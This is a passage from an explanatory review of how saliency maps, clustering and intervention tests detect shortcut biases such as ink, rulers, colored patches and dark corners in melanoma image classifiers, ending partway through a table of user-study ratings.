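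To see whether the measure responds to bias, they trained one model on the original photographs, one on a selection in which 66 percent of each class had ink, and one on inked photographs only. In the last two sets, ink carries no information about the diagnosis. The original model's saliency on ink varied more between diagnoses, as it should if the measure works, and was high for melanoma. Balancing the ink reduced the variance between diagnoses from 0.007 to 0.003, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). With the second summary, the pattern appeared for GradCAM but not for Kernel SHAP.

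Pfau and colleagues then tested whether saliency on ink could predict mistakes. They measured accuracy on the photographs with the least saliency on ink, then gradually added the rest. As they added photographs, accuracy rose for melanomas and seborrheic keratoses (common harmless growths) combined, and fell for the other diagnoses combined. They took this as a sign that the model treats ink as evidence of melanoma or seborrheic keratosis.

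The correlations are strong (0.81 and −0.89, where 1 and −1 are perfect), but they overstate the evidence. Each group of photographs contains all the earlier ones, so the points aren't independent. Each map also explains whichever diagnosis the model gave, so if melanoma maps tend to highlight ink for any reason, photographs wrongly called melanoma will have high ink saliency even when the ink didn't cause the error. When all diagnoses were pooled, two of the four combinations of saliency method and summary failed to predict mistakes.

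The most convincing result in *Global Saliency* comes from a test without saliency maps, in which Pfau and colleagues replaced everything in each photograph except the ink with the photograph's average color. The original model gave the same diagnosis for 52 percent of the photographs, even though the lesion was gone. The model trained on balanced ink changed its diagnosis to "other" for 79 percent. Some of the 52 percent may already have had the diagnosis that the original model gives to a nearly blank picture, but the contrast between the models suggests that balancing the ink helped.

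It is less clear why ink should suggest melanoma. Melanomas had less ink than the average lesion in the dataset, so a model that had only learned how often ink appears with each diagnosis should not have favored melanoma for images with ink. Pfau and colleagues suggest the reason is that ink looks like dark pigment, but they didn't test this.

### Clustering the maps

Global saliency requires a developer to know which artifact to measure. Clustering doesn't. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts saliency maps into groups of similar ones:

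1. Make a map for every photograph of one class. They used LRP, the method that divides the score among the units of each layer back to the pixels.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of maps is.
3. Use the similarities to divide the maps into clusters.
4. Look at examples from each cluster and decide whether what they highlight is a legitimate reason for the classification.

The similarity of maps hᵢ and hⱼ can be measured as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 for very different ones. Developers choose the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from these similarities. Suppose three maps all highlight the lesion and three others all highlight a dark corner, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. The eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the two zeros before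 the jump indicate two clusters. With real maps, the first eigenvalues are only close to zero, so developers look for a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used saliency maps to study how an older type of classifier, not a neural network, recognized horses in a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. The maps formed four clusters, each showing a different strategy. One cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted a photographer's source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier classified it as a horse.

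Their second discovery is more similar to the dark corners. They had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and their neural network used the plain blue padding to recognize airplanes. They had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it, as the clusters had suggested.

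Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to datasets with too many classes to examine individually. They rank the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so that people can start with the most suspicious. When they applied the larger framework to ISIC 2019, they chose the colored patches, which they call band-aids, because people already knew that these appeared only beside nevi, not because clustering had discovered them.

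Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to 82 percent accuracy and estimated which change in its internal responses corresponds to a patch. Adding this change at a late layer for every photograph raised the average nevus probability from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11. The network was evidently very sensitive to something associated with patches. However, the change might also include other features of the nevi photographed with patches, and the maps used to rule this out cover only three photographs.

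*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) ran the clustering on ISIC 2019 itself, and the photographs with patches formed an isolated cluster. The paper found rulers and ink with a second technique, which picks out individual features inside the network and shows the photographs in which each one contributed most. On hand X-rays, this technique also revealed that networks were using the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand. No cluster corresponded to the "L", so a network can have shortcuts that clustering doesn't reveal.

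In Pahde and colleagues' VGG-16 network, 45.5 percent of the saliency fell on the patch in photographs with a patch, 24.2 percent on the ruler in those with a ruler, and 18.4 percent on the ink in those with ink. After they retrained the last layer with a penalty for using these areas, the shares fell to 15.7, 8.5 and 14.6 percent, and the patch cluster disappeared.

Such percentages do not reliably measure how much an artifact affects the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with a line of text added to one class. When every test photograph contained the text, an EfficientNet's accuracy was 30.2 percent. One correction method raised this to 79.4 percent, so the text had become much less harmful. Yet the share of saliency on the text rose slightly, from 63.9 to 65.6 percent, which on its own would have suggested that the correction had failed.

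### A marker in every photograph

Developers can also use saliency maps to check whether a network ignores an artifact that appears in every image. In *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images*, Lihacova, Bondarenko and colleagues (2022) photographed each lesion four times, under green, red, infrared and violet light. They placed a black marker on the skin to align the pictures. Because every lesion had a marker, its presence couldn't indicate the diagnosis, and they expected a well-trained network to ignore it.

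When they tried ConvNeXt, a large modern network, many of its maps highlighted the marker. They attributed this to overfitting caused by the high resolution of the images and the network's large capacity, and chose a much smaller network with about 32,000 adjustable weights. They then used saliency maps to check that it relied on the lesion. Their published example is a map of a benign pigmented lesion, with high values over almost the whole lesion, but they don't report how many maps they examined or how many included the marker.

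Highlighting the marker isn't necessarily a mistake. It had the same shape in every photograph, so a network could in principle use it to judge the lesion's size, as a doctor uses a ruler. Testing this would require changing the marker's size without changing the lesion.

Lihacova and colleagues also show a saliency map that highlights a colored patch, from a network trained on ISIC images. They call it an unmistakable sign of overfitting, but it reflects a dataset bias, because the patches in the archive are associated with benign lesions. Unlike overfitting, this bias would not lower the score on held-out images.

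### Biases that a map cannot locate

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artifacts with a clear position in the image, such as rulers and patches, from those without one, such as slight shifts in color or brightness between devices. A network can rely heavily on the second kind while its saliency maps look normal.

Suppose GradCAM uses an 8-by-8 grid, and the network averages each feature map to calculate its score. A filter that responds to reddish light adds 1.0 to all 64 cells, and another that responds to the lesion adds 5.0 to four cells. Redness contributes 64/64 = 1.0 to the score, and the lesion contributes 20/64, or about 0.31. But the lesion's cells are 6.0 on the map and the others are 1.0, so the lesion stands out even though redness contributed about three times as much to the score.

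Kernel SHAP can also miss a color cast. If the cast changes the score by 0.20 and the effect is spread evenly over 50 regions, each region's share is only 0.004, which would be hard to see next to a lesion with a value of 0.375. If the developer fills hidden regions with skin color from the same photograph, the cast remains in every version, and no region's value reflects it.

Color does seem to matter on real images. *ICON decomposition* reports a correlation of 0.22 between red color and nevi in ISIC 2019, slightly stronger than the 0.18 between rulers and melanoma. *From What to How* (2025) examined a melanoma classifier built on a large image-and-text model. The researchers split the classifier's internal responses into simpler components, and two of the most influential ones responded to a red or pink background. They confirmed this bias by altering the redness of whole test photographs,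 which lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 59.9 percent on melanomas and raised it from 68.1 to 82.8 percent on other lesions.

| Bias | What a saliency map can show | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, ruler or ink | The artifact's position | Add or remove it |
| Dark corners | The corners, but not other traces of the camera | Cover them, and test on other cameras |
| Color cast or lighting | Usually no particular region | Change the color of the whole photograph |
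| Too few dark-skinned patients | Nothing specific | Compare accuracy between skin tones |
| Class imbalance | Nothing specific | Compare sensitivity and specificity |

Dark corners can be a sign of which camera took the picture. If a developer saw them highlighted on a saliency map and cropped them out, the network might still have other clues to the camera, such as its color balance.

Class imbalance affects how readily a network predicts each diagnosis. In Kernel SHAP, a general tendency to predict "nevus" would appear mainly in the score with every region hidden, which isn't part of the map.

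Skin tone bias is harder to find with saliency maps because, although skin tone is visible, the bias often comes from photographs missing from the training set. In *A Step Towards Exposing Bias in Trained Deep Convolutional Neural Network Models*, Omeiza (2019) suggests testing a model on a group that might be missing and examining the maps, and mentions skin disease as an important use. But he demonstrated his version of GradCAM only on everyday pictures and says he has no quantitative measure of bias. A network can highlight a lesion on dark skin and still misdiagnose it, so accuracy for each skin tone is much better evidence than the maps. Comparing accuracy may still not isolate the cause, since Pahde and colleagues note that a network can confuse color patterns in a lesion with natural variation in skin tone.

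### How recent papers use the maps

Several recent papers do look for specific artifacts. Pahde and colleagues' 2025 method starts with a few photographs that contain, say, a ruler, and finds the direction h in the network's internal responses that separates them from the rest. Each new photograph x then gets a bias score:

s = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of the network's responses to the photograph. People check the highest-scoring photographs, correct the labels and repeat. A saliency map of this score, rather than of the melanoma score, shows where the ruler is. The method saves a lot of labeling, but someone first has to notice a ruler, by clustering maps or some other way.

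*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also starts from a known artifact, the colored patches beside benign lesions. The researchers replaced the patches by hand with clean skin from the same photograph and used the edited images to correct an EfficientNet. This work shows that developers can reduce a bias once they know about it. However, people had already named most of the artifacts that these methods deal with in skin images, so there is still little evidence that saliency maps uncover unknown biases in melanoma classifiers.

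Other papers present saliency maps mainly to reassure readers. *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* (Tera, Chinthaginjala et al., 2026) reports 95.94 percent accuracy on HAM10000 and concludes that its classifier uses medical characteristics rather than spurious correlations. Its GradCAM example has a bright spot in a corner, which the paper interprets as a sign of irregular borders, sudden color changes or asymmetry. The paper reports that this pattern occurs in 87.3 percent of malignant melanomas and 12.4 percent of benign lesions, and that covering the corner lowers the model's confidence by 80 percentage points.

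A dataset bias could also explain both results. An artifact that is much more common in melanoma images would produce the same difference between the classes, and covering it would lower the confidence of any model that relied on it. The covering test is good evidence that the model uses the region, but it can't show that the reason is medical.

Some evidence suggests that the highlighted corner was not black. Tera and colleagues report that seven explanation methods agreed closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.93. Two of these, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, compare the photograph with a black image and therefore give no importance to black pixels. If these two highlighted the same corner as the others, it probably contained something other than black pixels, which could still have been an artifact.

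The GradCAM maps also explain only one part of the system, the ResNet-50 network that extracts features from the photograph. Three other models, all based on decision trees, then make the diagnosis from a selection of those features and from measurements of color, texture and shape. A bright corner on a map may therefore reflect a feature that these three models never receive.

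## Tests that add, remove or cover an artifact

A saliency map can suggest that a classifier relied on an artifact. An intervention test checks this by changing the artifact and leaving the lesion alone. Suppose a photograph gets a melanoma score of 0.30, and the same photograph with ink added beside the lesion gets 0.70. The ink raised the score by 0.40, since the lesion, the patient and the camera are the same in both versions. Researchers can average such differences over hundreds of photographs and count how many diagnoses change.

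Like an intervention test, Kernel SHAP measures changes in the classifier's score, but it averages them over many altered versions of the photograph, including some with most of the lesion hidden. An intervention test needs only one alteration, which researchers can make as realistic as possible.

The edit itself may change the score by leaving traces that the network responds to, as blacked-out regions do, or by removing part of the lesion along with the artifact. A useful control is to make the same edit where there is no artifact and check whether the score stays the same. Even if the edit is perfect, a network can react strongly to an object that it never saw in training. In that case the artifact affects the score, but the network didn't learn this from a bias in its training data.

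### Ink and scale bars on the same lesions

Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University tested a commercial network that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they photographed 107 nevi and 23 melanomas with and without gentian violet, a surgical marking ink. They then cropped the marked photographs by hand to cut out the ink. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

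| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Nevi wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms, but the AUC fell by less than 0.05. This is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the opening example with seven lesions, the lowest score was 0.1. If ink moved every score halfway to 1, the lowest would be 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, specificity would fall from 75 percent to zero, but the AUC would still be 0.75, so a developer who reported only the AUC would miss the effect.

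Cropping left 3 false alarms, compared with 17 in the photographs that never had ink, so removing the ink can't explain the whole reduction. Cropping also removed surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change could have helped. Comparing the first two rows therefore gives much better evidence about ink than comparing the last two.

Winkler and colleagues also made plain gradient maps, which, like the intervention, pointed to the blue ink markings as a source of the false alarms. The maps alone could not have shown that the ink would more than triple the number of false alarms. Neither test explains why the network treats ink as a sign of melanoma, though Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanomas it was trained on.

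The group then tested scale bars, the printed rulers that some dermatoscopes add to the picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added bars from six manufacturers to photographs of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They ran all seven versions of each photograph through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. On the photographs without a bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0 percent and a specificity of 87.9 percent.

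None of the six bars significantly changed sensitivity, but four lowered specificity to between 0 and 43.9 percent. At 0 percent, the network flagged every nevus. Only two bars significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to chance. So at least two of the four bars that lowered specificity mainly raised scores without changing their order much.

The effect differed between manufacturers, and two of the six bars had no significant effect on specificity. A developer who examined saliency maps only for photographs with one of those two bars might wrongly conclude that the network ignores rulers.

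According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, the group checked whether digital bars were as realistic as printed ones and found no significant difference between superimposed rulers and real ones. No one has compared what maps and interventions show about this network's response to rulers. Pahde and colleagues' maps also highlighted rulers, but for a different network.

### Colored patches, removed and inserted

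Nauta and colleagues removed colored patches from skin images by inpainting, in which a program fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. They took an inpainting network trained on celebrity faces and trained it further on dermoscopic images without patches, so that it would fill the holes with skin. They also had to enlarge the outlines of the patches, because the network might use any remaining rim of color to paint the patch back in.

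As a control, they inpainted random ellipses in test photographs that had no patch. Sensitivity fell from 90.2 to 87.0 percent and specificity rose from 53.7 to 55.9 percent, so the inpainting itself had only a small effect. Most of the large changes came from ellipses that covered part of the lesion. In a few photographs the ellipse covered ruler marks, and the melanoma score dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in these data, so the control seems to have revealed a second bias by accident.

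To measure reliance on patches, Nauta and colleagues calculated the mean absolute deviation over the set A of benign test photographs with a patch:

MAD = (1/|A|) Σ |P(benign | patch removed) − P(benign | patch present)|

The absolute value keeps opposite changes from canceling out. If removing the patch raises one score by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, the ordinary average of the changes is zero but the MAD is 0.3. Because the MAD doesn't show the direction of a change, they also counted how many scores moved the wrong way and how many diagnoses changed.

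The original network had a MAD of 0.268, and 99.7 percent of the scores moved towards malignant. They then did the reverse and pasted patches into 361 photographs of malignant lesions, leaving out those in which the patch would have covered the lesion. They also trained a second network after replacing every patch in the training data with inpainted skin.

| Test photographs | Original network | Network trained without patches |
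|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch: specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch replaced by skin: specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, as photographed: sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted: sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The original network found 320 of the 361 cancers, but only 69 when a patch was inserted beside the lesion. Inserting a patch harmed performance far more than removing one, probably because a benign lesion still looks benign without its patch, whereas a patch beside a malignant lesion conflicts with the lesion's appearance and can outweigh it. A developer who only removed patches would have underestimated the danger to patients.

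In the last row, the second network's sensitivity fell by 33 percentage points, although it had never seen a patch in training and so couldn't have learned that patches mean benign. To check whether the patches were hiding something important, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas instead, and the large drops disappeared. They suspect that the network gave unreliable scores because patches were unlike anything in its training data. If the original network reacted the same way, this could account for nearly half of its 70-point drop, and the rest would be a better estimate of the effect of the dataset bias.

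Patches also inflated the original network's specificity, which was 75.0 percent on the full test set but 53.7 percent on photographs without patches. In the photographs with patches, replacing the patches with skin lowered specificity only to 78.8 percent, still far above 53.7, so these photographs must have been easier to classify for some other reason. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the lesions in them were more clearly benign. The photographs may also have kept other traces of the clinic, such as its lighting.

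Saliency maps and interventions both indicate that networks use the patches, although the evidence comes from different networks. A developer could not have predicted from the share of saliency on the patch in Pahde and colleagues' maps that a patch would make a network miss most of the cancers.

### Hiding the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues hid the lesion instead of the artifact. If a classifier still does better than chance without the lesion, it must be using other information. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei cite the work as evidence that networks use the skin around a lesion. Nauta and colleagues cite it as an early demonstration that classifiers use the colored patches.

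This approach can reveal a problem before anyone has identified a specific artifact, which the tests with ink and patches can't do. But it doesn't identify the source of the information, some of which may be legitimate. Sun-damaged skin around a lesion, for example, is relevant to the patient's risk. The shape of the covering also matters, because a black mask that follows the lesion's outline still reveals its size and irregularity.

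Training a new network on the covered photographs can show that the lesion's surroundings contain clues to the diagnosis, but not that an existing network used those clues when the lesion was visible. Pfau and colleagues instead gave images with everything but the ink removed to the network they had already trained, so their result applies directly to that network.

### Dark corners

Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, counted how often dark corners appear with each diagnosis, which Young and colleagues had not done. In 9,810 images from ISIC datasets, half of them melanomas, they found dark corners in 42 percent of the melanomas and 12 percent of the other lesions. A network trained on these images could therefore learn to treat dark corners as a sign of melanoma.

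In Young and colleagues' main example, a model whose maps highlighted the corners misclassified a melanoma as a nevus. If the model had learned the association with melanoma that Pewton and Yap found in their counts, the corners would have pushed its score towards the correct answer. The corners could still have caused the error, because the counts cover a mix of datasets and Young and colleagues trained the model on a small sample of HAM10000, where the association may have been different.

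The simplest way to remove dark corners is to crop the photograph to a square that fits inside the round field of view, but this loses more than a third of the visible skin, because even the largest such square covers only 2/π of the circle, or 64 percent. Pewton and Yap instead locate the edge of the circle, trim any border that contains no skin, enlarge the rest and inpaint the remaining dark areas. In their tests, removing the corners shifted the GradCAM maps towards the lesion but made only a marginal difference to classification.

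A follow-up with a stricter design, *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), helps to explain this. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that all had them. Half of each set were melanomas. They then inpainted the corners with two standard algorithms, Navier-Stokes and Telea, and tested the same network again. They also compared the average brightness of the GradCAM maps inside and outside the circle of visible skin. The table gives the Telea results, and a negative brightness difference means the map was brighter over the dark corners than over the skin.

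| Dark share of the photograph | Specificity, before → after removal | Sensitivity, before → after removal | Map brightness, inside minus outside (before removal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24% | 32% → 30% | 86% → 86% | −0.5 |
| 25–49% | 24% → 30% | 91% → 88% | −40.6 |
| 50% or more | 1% → 50% | 99% → 72% | −48.4 |

The network classified nearly every image with large dark corners as melanoma, and removing the corners restored much of its specificity. An earlier study added artificial corners to 233 photographs and also found that large ones significantly reduced specificity, though Pewton and Yap object that the study was small and tested only one network. Small corners made almost no difference on average. They are the most common, which would explain why removing corners from the whole collection changed so little in 2022.

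The network had never seen a dark corner in training, so it can't have learned to associate corners with melanoma. Yet large corners pushed its predictions strongly towards melanoma, which Pewton and colleagues suggest is because melanomas are often dark brown or black. Its GradCAM maps also highlighted the dark areas, so a developer who saw them might have wrongly concluded that the training data were biased. Both the map and the intervention correctly show that the corners affect this network's predictions, but neither can show the source of the effect, so a developer also has to count the corners in the training images.

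When half the photograph is dark, the inpainting algorithm has to generate half the image, which may partly explain the loss of sensitivity in the last row. The overall AUC was 0.61 with the corners and 0.65 after Telea inpainting, both far below the network's 0.88 on validation images without corners. The corners may therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The images with corners probably also differ in their cameras and patients, and comparing different photographs doesn't separate these effects from that of the corners.

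The maps highlighted medium dark corners almost as strongly as large ones, but removing the medium ones raised specificity by only 6 points, compared with 49 for the large ones. One likely reason is that software usually rescales each GradCAM map so that its brightest point has the same value. Brightness then shows where the strongest evidence in a photograph is, but not how much it changes the score. The inpainting may also have removed only part of the corners' effect.

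A second network shows the opposite disagreement. Its maps highlighted the lesion, but on photographs with large dark corners, the corners caused most of its false alarms. Pewton and colleagues trained it on the same images after adding artificial dark corners with hard edges. On the photographs with large corners, its maps were brighter over the skin than those of any other network they tested, but its specificity was only 13 percent. It rose to 62 percent when they inpainted the corners. The filter responses over the lesion also depend on its surroundings, which could explain the disagreement.

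Pewton and colleagues try to connect map brightness with performance, but one of their comparisons uses the wrong sensitivity figure. They link the strong highlighting of large corners by the network trained on clean images to a sensitivity of 39 percent. In their tables, that figure belongs to a different network, and the network trained on clean images had a sensitivity of 99 percent.

### Training networks to ignore the artifact

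If a developer changes a network so that it ignores an artifact, the network's saliency maps and scores should both change. It matters more whether the network then does better on photographs from other sources.

Rieger and colleagues used the explanations themselves to correct a network. As Nauta and colleagues describe it, the method adds a penalty during training whenever the network gives importance to a region that someone has marked as irrelevant, in this case the colored patches. In outline, the network minimizes:

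total loss = classification error + λ × importance of the patch region

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Rieger and colleagues reported a modest improvement on the ISIC test set. Nauta and colleagues instead trained on inpainted images and found almost no overall change, with sensitivity falling from 90.2 to 86.8 percent and specificity rising from 75.0 to 77.5 percent. Neither result shows how the classifiers would perform in a new clinic, because patches appear only beside benign lesions in these test sets too.

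Adding dark corners to the training images requires no outlines or penalties, but the results depend on how realistic the corners are. Hard-edged corners raised specificity on photographs with large real corners only from 1 to 13 percent. When Pewton and colleagues blurred the edge to imitate a real one, specificity reached 80 percent, but sensitivity fell from 99 to 39 percent. The AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, so the training had mostly replaced false alarms with missed melanomas.

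Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried "unlearning", which removes information about an artifact from the network's internal features. In the version called Learning Not to Learn, one output predicts the diagnosis and a second predicts whether the photograph contains ink. The second output learns to detect ink as well as it can, but the shared layers below receive its gradient with the sign reversed. If θ stands for the weights of those layers and η for the step size, the main part of each update is:

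θ ← θ − η (∂L_diagnosis/∂θ − μ ∂L_ink/∂θ)

Each L is the error of one output, and μ controls the strength of the unlearning. The minus sign before μ makes the shared layers change so that ink becomes harder to detect. The full method adds a term that reduces the information the features carry about ink.

An alternative method, Turning a Blind Eye, pushes the second output towards equal probabilities for "ink" and "no ink". Its confusion loss is the average of −log p over the possible answers. The loss is 1.20 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when both are 0.5. A hybrid method combines this loss with the reversed gradient.

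To make the bias severe enough to measure, the researchers exaggerated it in 35,574 ISIC training images by removing those of benign lesions with ink marks and duplicating those of melanomas with ink marks. They made a separate set for rulers in the same way. They tested the networks on Winkler and colleagues' photographs of lesions with and without ink, and on the unmarked photographs with rulers added digitally.

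| AUC on the altered photographs | With ink | With rulers |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.949 | 0.958 |

Without ink or rulers, every network scored at least 0.990. All three methods recovered part of the loss, and none recovered all of it.

They also compared plain gradient maps by eye. When the photograph contained ink, the ordinary network's map had fewer bright pixels on the lesion and possibly more on the ink. After training with Learning Not to Learn, the bright pixels were back around the lesion. This agrees with the change in AUC, but it is an impression from a few maps, and they describe it cautiously.

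For the test on new data, they trained a larger network, ResNeXt-101, on the original ISIC images without the exaggerated bias. The Atlas and MClass collections each provided two test sets, one of dermoscopic images and one of ordinary clinical photographs. The Asan set consists of clinical photographs from a hospital in Seoul. The table shows AUCs.

| What the network unlearned | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | Asan, clinical | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, clinical |
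|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.744 |
| Ink (Learning Not to Learn) | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Ink (Turning a Blind Eye) | 0.788 | 0.658 | 0.768 | 0.889 | 0.851 |
| Rulers (hybrid) | 0.818 | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.886 | 0.882 |
| Camera (Turning a Blind Eye) | 0.817 | 0.674 | 0.857 | 0.908 | 0.768 |

Learning Not to Learn had done best on the inked photographs, and its saliency had moved back to the lesion. On new data, however, it made the network worse in four of the five test sets. This is a good reason not to take a corrected map as proof of a better classifier, though the two results don't directly contradict each other because the experiments used different networks and training images. Performance may have dropped because doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so removing everything that predicts ink could also remove some of what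 makes a lesion look worrying.

Some of the gains may be due to chance. Each MClass set has only 20 malignant lesions, and by the usual formula an AUC of 0.85 on such a set has a standard error of about 0.06. A shorter table in the main text also overstates the gains, because its "baseline" row comes from a weaker network, EfficientNet-B3. On the Asan photographs, that network scored 0.477, while ResNeXt-101 without unlearning scored 0.768.

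Bissoto, Valle and Avila tried to unlearn seven artifacts at once in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast* (2020). They concluded, according to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, that Learning Not to Learn was not ready for the task, although it helped on some photographs very different from the training data. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the seven corrections may have interfered with one another. Their own results with pairs of corrections partly support this, since one combination of camera and ink unlearning lowered the AUC on the Atlas dermoscopic images to 0.573.

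Unlearning the camera with Turning a Blind Eye gave the most consistent benefit, raising AUC on four of the five test sets and barely changing it on the fifth. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had no record of which camera took each picture, so on ISIC's advice they used the image dimensions as a substitute. A camera's color and sharpness affect the whole photograph, so a saliency map would probably not have led them to this correction.

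## Experiments with planted artifacts

An intervention test can't show whether a network learned from its training images to use an artifact, as Pewton and colleagues' results with dark corners illustrate. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting an artifact in one class of the training images. They train a network on these images, confirm that it relies on the artifact, and check whether saliency maps highlight it. They also train a network on clean images, because a useful saliency method should highlight the artifact only for the network that relies on it.

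### Confirming that the network uses the artifact

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in hand radiographs classified by bone age, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artifacts were a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background, and each appeared in only one class. In the hand radiographs, for example, they added the tag to the pre-puberty class.

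They measured each network's reliance on an artifact with a "spurious score". If j is the class with the planted artifact, the score is:

P(network predicts j with the artifact added | it did not predict j without it)

Suppose a network assigns 150 untagged hands to other age groups. If adding the tag changes 135 of these predictions to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. They trained five networks for each condition from different random starting weights.

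A high score shows that the tag is usually enough to change the network's answer, but the network may still use the bones when the tag is present. A map that highlights both could therefore be correct.

### Scores for known and unknown artifacts

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare maps in three ways:

- **Known artifact:** the biased network's map of an image with the artifact, compared with an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high score is good.
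- **Unknown artifact:** the biased and sound networks' maps of the same clean image. A high score is bad, because a developer who had no images with the artifact would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** the two networks' maps of the same image with the artifact. A high score is bad, because the sound network would appear to be biased too.

The experiments covered the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not GradCAM or Kernel SHAP. The table gives the results for two of these methods on hand radiographs. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored close to the plain gradient.

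| Measure | Gradient, tag | Guided Backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided Backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artifact | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown artifact | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but largely missed the blur. Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting the known tag, but it also gave the most false alarms. This fits its tendency to trace edges, since a printed tag has sharp edges.

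False alarms are a serious problem for the other methods too. With the plain gradient, maps of tagged hands had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.65 for the biased network and 0.56 for the sound one. On the dog photographs, the sound network's maps were closer to the ideal than the biased network's (0.76 against 0.71). A developer who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the network relied on it.

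The blur result is less certain than the table suggests. Another table in the appendix gives the gradient a score of 0.70 for what seems to be the same comparison on blurred hands, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The two tables nearly agree on the tag, with scores of 0.65 and 0.68. If the ideal map for the blur marks the whole background, it may also be too strict, because a network could recognize a blur from a few places and a faithful map would highlight only those.

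### How to read a similarity of 0.37

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a tag that the developer doesn't know about. But on their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high, so a score of 0.37 means that the biased and sound networks gave quite different maps of the same untagged hand. Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.75 fits their conclusion much better.

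Adebayo and colleagues don't report how similar the maps of two separately trained sound networks are, although they had five networks per condition and could have calculated this baseline. If the baseline were 0.80, a similarity of 0.37 between a biased and a sound network would suggest that the bias had changed the maps. If the baseline were also 0.37, the difference could be ordinary variation between networks, which Young and colleagues found even between equally accurate melanoma models.

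A low score such as 0.37 doesn't show that a developer would notice the bias either, because someone checking a new classifier usually has no sound copy to compare it with. The classifier's maps could differ greatly from those of a sound network and still look normal.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on this score. To confirm that a network relies on a visible artifact, a developer should use images that contain it and make maps for the class the artifact favors. For example, if dark corners seem to make the network more likely to predict nevus, the developer should make nevus maps for photographs with dark corners. This only helps with artifacts the developer already suspects.

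### Ratings by 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible artifacts.

Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad saliency maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced each prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

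| Participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Biased network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Biased network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
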